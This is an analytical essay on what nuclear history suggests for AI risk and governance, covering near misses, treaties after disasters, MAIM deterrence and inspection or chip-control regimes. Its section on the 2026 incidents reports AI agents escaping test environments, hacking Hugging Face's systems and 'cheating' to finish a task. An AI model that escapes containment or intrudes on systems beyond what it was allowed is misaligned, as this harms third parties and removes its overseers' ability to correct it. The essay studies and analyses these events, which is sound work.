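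Whether a close call leads to restraint depends partly on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when close calls encourage risk-taking and when they discourage it, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that people can see the same event as a disaster that was avoided, which makes the system look resilient, or as a disaster that almost happened, which makes it look vulnerable. People who see resilience take fewer precautions. Evidence of actual harm makes it easier to see vulnerability.

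*Interpreting near misses* (Sandman, 2014) reports that even people who heard that only luck had prevented an accident were about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no close call. The more alarming description removed the false reassurance but did not make people more careful beyond that level.

Historians' descriptions of nuclear close calls may have similar effects. Tertrais's account of responsible leaders is reassuring, while Pelopidas's account of luck is a warning. Both writers know far more about the events than the participants in these experiments knew about the space mission, but a leader who reads a short briefing may know little more than the participants did.

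Reassurance is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an engineer does not know whether a certain fault causes disaster one time in ten or one time in 1,000, and thinks the two equally likely. The average chance of disaster is about 5 per cent per fault. If the fault then happens 20 times without harm, the lower figure becomes much more likely:

0.999^20 / (0.999^20 + 0.9^20) = 0.980 / (0.980 + 0.122) ≈ 89%

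The average chance per fault is now about 1.2 per cent, so the engineer is right to worry less about the next one. Sandman contrasts the engineer with safety professionals, who often know roughly how many close calls it takes to produce one accident. If they know that one fault in 100 leads to disaster, they take a rise from two faults a year to six as a warning that the yearly risk has roughly tripled, while other people take the extra close calls as good news.

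Nobody knows the ratio for nuclear war, so a general who takes sixty close calls that ended safely as good news is making the same calculation as the engineer. The calculation is sound, but it does not show that the risk is negligible.

All these experiments used invented situations with little at stake for the participants, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon cites a 1998 study of two hurricanes that approached South Carolina in 1996. Many residents evacuated before the first, which missed them, but this experience had little effect on their decisions about the second.

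Evidence from working organisations is also mixed. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied two decades of faults on unmanned NASA flights and found that staff reported fewer close calls when the agency gave less attention to safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley also studied American airlines. The airlines became safer after accidents and obviously dangerous close calls, but not after close calls that seemed harmless, according to the Georgetown McDonough School of Business.

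That pattern fits the nuclear record. B-52 accidents scattered plutonium over Spain and Greenland. The harm was visible and involved two allied governments, and the airborne alert soon ended. The 1961 accident at Goldsboro could have been far worse, but it did not end the alert.

### Disasters that led to agreements, and some that did not

People who expect an AI warning shot to bring governments together often cite the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The response to Chernobyl is easier to understand alongside other well-documented shocks from the same discussions. The four events below were followed by very different amounts of cooperation. They were chosen because they are well known, so they are not a representative sample of disasters.

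| Event | Harm | What was in place beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, with very little radiation released | The IAEA, which had the Soviet Union and the United States as members | No treaty; more voluntary safety reviews |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Loss of the layer that blocks ultraviolet light | A UN negotiating process and substitutes for the chemicals responsible | The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, in 1987 |
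| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | The IAEA, with experts who could draft a treaty quickly | Two binding conventions within five months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Between 15 and 35 million extra deaths | The World Health Organization and existing health regulations | A pandemic treaty in 2025, without American participation or direct enforcement |

The amount of harm does not predict the response. COVID-19 killed by far the most people but produced a weak treaty after more than three years of talks. The ozone treaty was the most successful of these agreements, and governments signed it before most of the expected harm had happened.

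Preparation explains more of the response to the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The Soviet government at first tried to hide the accident and admitted it only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. But the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which both blocs trusted and which had the technical and legal staff to draft agreements. Without such a body, governments would first have had to agree on who should call a meeting.

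The ozone treaty took longer to prepare. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases commonly used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy ozone, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time scientists found the ozone hole, a UN body was already organising negotiations and the chemical company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes, which gave it a reason to support the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz, who found the scientific evidence convincing, helped persuade the Reagan administration to support it.

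Clear evidence of the cause also helped. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to a single reactor. Governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and the dispute made cooperation between the United States and China harder. At Three Mile Island the cause was clear, but nothing dangerous crossed a border, so other governments treated the accident as an American problem.

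An event that produces no treaty may still be useful later. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their safety records. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world used that institute as the model for an international association.

These explanations are limited because there are only a handful of cases and at least as many possible conditions for success, so it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA had more experience by then, but it led only to a non-binding plan. A capable organisation was also in place when COVID-19 appeared, but it could not overcome the rivalry between its members.

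The successful agreements also required relatively little of the governments that signed them. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl require governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and they make it easier to ask for help. Neither superpower lost a military advantage by signing them. An agreement to limit nuclear arsenals or frontier AI would require rivals to give up something they think they need against each other, so Chernobyl is a better guide to agreements on reporting AI accidents than to agreements on slowing AI development.

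The test ban of 1963 fits the same pattern. Negotiators already had a draft and a place to discuss it, and both leaders could see a benefit in signing. A shock speeds up work that people have already begun, but does much less otherwise. Bidgood reached a similar conclusion about Kennedy from a different set of events.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The main model involved was one OpenAI used only for internal research.

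Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Between 11 and 13 July, the AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing systems, took full control of at least one server and copied four private collections of code. They coordinated without human direction. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its products, services or customers' data.

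The week before OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out an attack on it from start to finish, according to Henrys in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the period of the attack described in its report. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

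Commentators disagreed immediately about whether the agent had run amok. On 22 July the journalist Claire Cameron (2026) wrote in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that it had. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the same magazine that day, quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who said the agent had not run amok but had done what it was asked to do, by cheating.

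Loss of control does not require malice. Woodward is right that nothing suggests the agents had turned against OpenAI, but for several days OpenAI could not correct the problem because it had not noticed it. It did regain control, so the incident is best described as a loss-of-control close call that caused real but limited harm.

OpenAI promised stricter limits on network access, more isolated test environments and better monitoring. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported that month. These measures did not prevent another failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

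In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI set out what it had changed. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

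Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

### A warning heeded, or one too remote to matter

These events can reasonably be seen as a warning that people heeded. OpenAI itself called the July incident a warning shot, published a technical account within seven weeks and twice stopped work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue. Its new rules go well beyond fixing the fault that let the agents out. Few of the nuclear organisations Sagan studied were as open about their mistakes.

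The incident also prompted calls for wider rules. Henrys reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, demanded mandatory independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that laboratories and government evaluators needed better ways to contain models, monitor them and tell the people affected when one escapes.

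There are also good reasons to expect the pressure to fade, since hardly anyone outside the two companies felt any effect. By contrast, when criminals attacked the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. A 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was technically more impressive, but it drew little lasting attention outside the security profession. Voters are even less likely to remember the copying of four collections of code.

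OpenAI's account could prompt either of the reactions Dillon describes. The phrase "warning shot" implies that the escape could have been a disaster. But OpenAI also stressed that the test conditions did not reflect its normal operations, which may lead people to conclude that the ordinary safeguards are sound. The experiments suggest that many readers will prefer the second interpretation, particularly if the next few incidents also do little harm, which may make escapes seem normal.

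Those who are alarmed may not want restraint, either. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, told reporters that agents using older models could already carry out similar attacks. If so, limits on a few leading laboratories would not remove the danger, and a government might decide to put better AI into its defences. In November 2025, after finding that attackers had misused its model Claude, Anthropic similarly argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. The same incident can therefore support Casar's case for regulation and another politician's case for building faster, much as the Cuban crisis supported both a test ban and a missile build-up.

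OpenAI's internal changes are the strongest evidence so far that a warning has been heeded. Like NORAD's changes, they make a particular kind of accident less likely without limiting what the organisation may build. OpenAI also had a second failure soon after the first, as NORAD did, which is a reason to doubt that its latest repairs will be the last it needs.

The Commission's investigations could extend the response beyond the companies' own rules, but they may fail on legal grounds. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would put tests like the one in July outside the Commission's reach.

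## Whether deterrence can work between rival AI projects

OpenAI can change its own rules, and the European Commission can investigate companies that operate in Europe, but neither can restrain an AI project that a rival government is determined to protect. A threat to wreck the project might restrain it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

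### Why a rival might not wait

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one country's superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not that country could control it. If the country kept control, it might invent weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that could defeat other countries' nuclear forces. They compare this advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If the country lost control, the superintelligence would also endanger countries that had no part in building it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project rather than wait.

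They think the most likely route to superintelligence is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Progress could then become very fast just as people lost track of what the systems were doing. One example of a red line that Hendrycks has suggested is thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

The responses escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project and secretly disrupt it. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to discuss these steps in advance, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

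Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) call it the default regime because they think the leading AI powers can already sabotage each other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax.

Even if governments can sabotage a rival's AI project, there is little sign that they are threatening to. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government is behaving as MAIM predicts. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute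 (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, raises a similar doubt in *Refining MAIM* (2025), asking why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but that makes MAIM a forecast of how governments will behave, and so far it has not come true.

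### How MAIM differs from MAD

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project and, if that fails, to attack other targets |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival completes a superintelligence |
| Visibility of the forbidden act | Sensors can detect missile launches, and nobody could miss the explosions | The work happens inside data centres and can look like ordinary research |
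| Clarity of the red line | Clear for an all-out attack, less clear for a small one | Unclear, because companies automate AI research step by step |
| Survivability of the threatening force | Submarines and mobile missiles can outlast a first strike | Uncertain, because the rival can fix security flaws, guard its data centres or spread out its computers |
| Cost of a mistaken strike | Millions of deaths, and probably retaliation | Anything from some lost work to a war between nuclear powers |

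The difference in timing has the largest consequences. Under MAD, a government can safely do nothing as long as its rival also does nothing, because it will still be able to retaliate later, whereas under MAIM a government that waits may lose its chance to stop the rival. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

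Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage can deter even if the victim does not know who was responsible, because a developer who expects somebody to wreck a project already has a reason not to start it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that precedent is not encouraging. Although Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, Perry World House judged in 2026 that those efforts had still not succeeded.

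MAIM leaves each side's AI projects exposed, rather than its people, whom Schelling wanted nuclear rivals to leave undefended. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting those projects in ways that another state might see as a drastic escalation.

### What a saboteur can take away

A government will go ahead with an AI project, as with a nuclear first strike, only if the chance of punishment is below G/(G + L), where G is its possible gain and L its possible loss. In the nuclear case L is much bigger than G, but under MAIM, G may be much bigger than L. Suppose a government values a successful project at 100 and would lose 10 if a rival sabotaged it. It would go ahead unless the chance of sabotage were above 100/110, or about 91 per cent.

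Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made this objection without the arithmetic in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's reply to the original proposal. A state that obeys the threat gives up its programme, which is about all a saboteur could take from it. MIRI adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, since developers can restore a saved copy of a model and continue. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

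A threat of wider war would be much harder to ignore. If L rose from 10 to 300, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. But the state would then rely on the most dangerous rungs of the ladder, where it threatens to punish the rival as well as stop the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even against a government that intends to race at any cost. It would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose slower methods that were less likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all talks and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would at least know that it intended to race.

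The gain may also be smaller than 100. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a slight lead in AI would let one country dominate the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of cognitive work. To dominate, a country might have to be many steps ahead of its rivals, and they could catch up by stealing its models. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would keep out the best-resourced states. If a project were worth 20 instead of 100, a 67 per cent chance of losing it would be enough to deter.

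The danger of superintelligence itself might seem to provide the missing deterrent. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not, once a race is under way. In a simplified version of the model, whoever deploys first wins V if the AI works as intended, and whoever comes second wins nothing. There is a chance p of a catastrophe that costs each side D, whichever side causes it. The expected results are

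first: (1 − p)V − pD

second: −pD

Going first is therefore better by (1 − p)V, and D cancels out. A larger catastrophe leaves both sides worse off but gives neither a reason to let the other go first. Tan contrasts this with MAD, where the ability to strike back makes it safe to wait.

The harm from a catastrophe, D, drops out of a government's decision only if its rival will deploy whatever happens. If the government could reliably stop its rival, it could avoid the catastrophe by also holding back itself, so D would affect its decision again. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could in principle make this possible, but only if spies found the rival's project in time and sabotage did more than delay it.

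### Catching a project in time

Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a rival's secret project. Its chance of missing the project for n months in a row is 0.8^n, so its chance of discovering it is

six-month project: 1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74%

two-month project: 1 − 0.8^2 = 36%

Spies who have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a rival's AI project have about a 74 per cent chance of discovering it within six months. If AI progress speeds up and the same project takes two months, they would need a 49 per cent chance each month to have the same overall chance. If it takes one week, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of discovering it at the original monthly rate.

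Sabotage also takes time to prepare. If the government needs a month to act on what it learns, the figures fall to 67 per cent for the six-month project and 20 per cent for the two-month one. Deterring a project worth 20 requires 67 per cent, so the threat is just about strong enough against the slow project and far too weak against the fast one, even if every attempt at sabotage succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to act. MIRI cites others who find a much faster recursion plausible. Nobody has seen a recursion happen, so no government can be sure how much time it would have.

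The 20 per cent figure could also be optimistic. In the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, data centres and computing power, which spies can count most easily, are unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. It surprised senior officials in Washington, even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Arnold adds that there is a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites.

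Watching more closely would bring more false alarms. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing for superintelligence, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Suppose spies watch 12 harmless projects, and each has a 1 per cent chance each month of looking like a bid for superintelligence. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

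1 − 0.99^144 ≈ 76%

NORAD's false alarms ended within minutes because other sensors could show that no missiles were coming. An intelligence agency may have no comparable way to confirm that a rival's data centre is harmless.

Arnold also warns that each side may decide to strike because it thinks the other is about to. Schelling's householder and burglar had the same problem, but here a successful surprise attack might leave the attacker with the only surviving superintelligence project. The spying adds to the tension, because an agent who can check on a rival's progress can probably steal its research too.

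### Where to draw the line

MIRI doubts that fully automated research is a usable red line, because once a country crosses it there may be almost no time left to respond. Companies will also reach it gradually, so a government that objects to AI systems doing all of a laboratory's research has to decide whether to act when they do half of it, or nine-tenths. A model trained to be good at programming is likely to be good at AI research too, and developers can improve it considerably after the main training run, in ways they do not fully foresee.

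Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. MIRI's own example of deterrence, American policy on Taiwan, is also deliberately vague about what the United States would do.

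In both examples, however, everyone would notice the forbidden act, whether a national blackout or an invasion fleet, even if the response is uncertain. A vague line is much less useful when outsiders can barely see the activity it forbids. AI projects may already be gradually approaching the line. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the current use of AI coding agents to build AI is arguably an early stage of recursion. Neither superpower has treated it as a reason for sabotage.

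Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can already see when its rival has crossed the line. The problem is less severe if ordinary spying reveals enough to start talks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with such spying and develop into formal verification. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to monitor. This would stop advanced AI development before it began, which would also delay many of the benefits.

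### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, threats to strike those targets are either not credible or would be catastrophic to carry out. In the 2025 reply, Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with near-paranoia and acts on poor information.

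Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, could stop working. Developers may use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software, and governments may guard important projects more closely. If that happened, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there.

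It is hard to say whether a leader would do that. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine either superpower going to war over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were plainly in the middle of recursive self-improvement. The threat may therefore be too weak to stop a project early on and most dangerous when the project is nearly finished.

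Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give frightened governments a smaller step to take before war. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real act of aggression.

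Their answer is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a race without MAIM would be peaceful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, concede that they cannot tell whether MAIM or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear escalation. There are other options, though. Mazarr's own proposal begins with a promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects.

### A regime that may expire

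MAIM depends on AI projects staying large, concentrated and easy to find, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that they may not. Better chips and more efficient algorithms reduce the number of machines needed for a given result, and developers are learning to train models on computers in several places. Bombing a few data centres would not stop either kind of progress. Eventually a state might be able to build a dangerous system without any facility large enough to attract attention.

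Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last indefinitely, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. Rendall similarly defends reducing nuclear risk now to allow time for a better solution. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to work towards something better, and a government that feels protected by its threats may see little urgency to negotiate.

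Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that MAIM could also make AI systems harder to control, because governments would train them to outwit the rival, resist its sabotage and police its projects, which could encourage the systems to seek power. They are unsure how much difference MAIM would make, since governments would want AI that favoured their own interests anyway. But the extra time could help safety researchers.

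### Protecting the data centres instead

Recent proposals from RAND would reverse MAIM's advice to leave AI projects exposed. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium combines a promise not to attack with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Governments would disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, strengthen cybersecurity and prepare society to cope with attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient, so that it can survive the arrival of AGI whoever develops it first. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, so it is closer to MAD than MAIM is.

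Resilience reduces the temptation to strike first, but it also protects a project that is about to lose control of its AI. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country gains a decisive lead.

The case for MAIM depends partly on how fast AI will advance. If progress is gradual, there may never be a moment that justifies an attack, and MAIM would add danger for little benefit. If recursive self-improvement takes only days or weeks, spies will probably miss it. MAIM is most useful between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to detect.

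### Whether AI could undermine nuclear second strikes

A rival's superintelligence might take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is one reason to fear it. This worry does not depend on MAIM, and narrower military AI could also raise it. An essay from the Modern War Institute warns that armed forces are building AI ever more deeply into nuclear command systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could weaken deterrence. Swarms of autonomous weapons might knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves. AI might analyse intelligence well enough to locate submarines and mobile missiles. And if AI speeds up military decisions, leaders may have less time to find a mistake or call each other on the hotline.

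In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. He thinks AGI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence, because a threatened state can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and because the attacker can never rehearse a real attack.

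A simple calculation shows how much the attacker would need. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker must destroy all of them to avoid retaliation. With a 90 per cent chance against each, the chance of destroying all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

In the earlier first-strike example, a government would attack only if it were about 99 per cent sure of complete success. To be that sure, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each submarine.

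That calculation assumes each submarine has to be found separately. A new kind of sensor might reveal all ten at once, and then hiding more submarines would not help much. AI could also help the side that is hiding. Another RAND report (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of four military contests that AI could reshape.

Superintelligence makes the question harder still. Rendall and colleagues cite the argument that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon is sceptical of arguments about something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but it gives no reason to think a disarming strike is likely.

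Even a false belief that AI has made a disarming first strike possible could be dangerous. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack first or keep its missiles ready to fire at short notice. Rendall and colleagues think a state falling behind might automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

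Automation might make nuclear threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments in which threats backed by automated systems were sometimes more credible because people had less control over them. These are a form of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," with the machine as the source of chance. The study also cites James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy and worries that machines whose reasoning nobody can follow will make it harder for rivals to read each other's signals.

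Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both writing in the RAND collection, disagree about whether a faster race would ease or worsen these fears. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else can do, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one. Brundage replies that speed is dangerous too, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but countries that fear sabotage or theft have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

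Governments could also try to reassure each other directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that controls built into AI chips might help a state guarantee that its AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. If rivals believed such a guarantee, they would have less reason to sabotage the state's AI project, but they would still have reason to fear it if the state could not control the AI.

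## Whether nuclear safeguards can be adapted to AI

Most people who look to nuclear history for ways to control AI focus less on threats than on the inspections, locks and reporting rules that governments built around nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked how the world could regulate AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the same example after an interviewer asked if he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer.

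Others use the nuclear comparison to argue for faster AI development rather than for inspections. Rebecca Gibbons, who writes on nuclear policy, gave examples in War on the Rocks in September 2026. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, so that the US would develop advanced AI first. In February 2025, US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

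### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic papers, preprints and the web for English-language studies, and included only those that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI.

The works fall into four groups. Some study the years around 1945, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb. Others, including work on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), use deterrence and arms races to analyze rivalry between states. A third group proposes international agencies and treaties. The fourth group, which is the newest and most optimistic, covers safety rules within one country and draws more on nuclear power and aviation than on weapons.

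Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful, though critics often reject the comparison because the two are so different. Concepts from nuclear strategy help people describe how the AI race differs from the Cold War. Radical plans such as international ownership of atomic energy make it easier to discuss equally radical plans for AI. People can also learn from nuclear failures. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI laboratory should not put off its safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind even if its security were as good as Los Alamos's.

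These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that any particular safeguard would work for AI. Hatz's selection rules also favour the comparison, since a researcher who sees no lessons in nuclear history is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it.

### An inspection agency

In 2023 Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. Projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests by an international authority. In other versions of the idea, the agency would also set standards, do research and share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate.

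The best argument for such an agency is that it would already exist when governments urgently needed it, as the IAEA did at the time of Chernobyl.

But the IAEA took a long time to build. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the agency, points out in Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority came more than a decade after the Second World War. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957. CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) judged that creating a similar body fast enough to keep up with AI was probably a "pipe dream". Nearly three years later, participants in a discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that no international mechanisms for governing AI existed.

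Roehrlich adds that countries building a regulator are also competing to lead the field. That competition has begun with AI. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy describes it as a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models, and notes that the United States has publicly committed to winning the AI race. The IAEA could act during Chernobyl partly because both superpowers were members. If the United States and China belonged to separate AI agencies, neither agency could check the projects in the other country that its own member fears most.

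An inspector also has to know what to look for. Roehrlich writes that even in nuclear energy, governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb. Inspectors can at least measure how enriched the uranium is. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has no clear line between civilian and military technology. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker, and an inspector could not tell from the data centre which it was doing.

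Many of the studies Hatz reviewed therefore advise against copying the IAEA in full. They propose dividing its work among several bodies, some modelled on aviation regulators or the international panel that assesses climate science. This would be easier to start, because a panel that only assesses evidence does not need permission to enter laboratories, but it would be a much weaker safeguard than the one Altman described.

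### Chips as the new uranium

Inspectors might do better to count something physical, such as chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, much as a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Minval reports that Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty under which only countries with good enough AI regulation could have powerful chips. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, offers a similar bargain in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

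Girish Sastry and colleagues argue in a 2024 study, summarised by Hatz, that governments can control chips in a way they can't control data and algorithms, because chips are physical objects and their supply chain is concentrated. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

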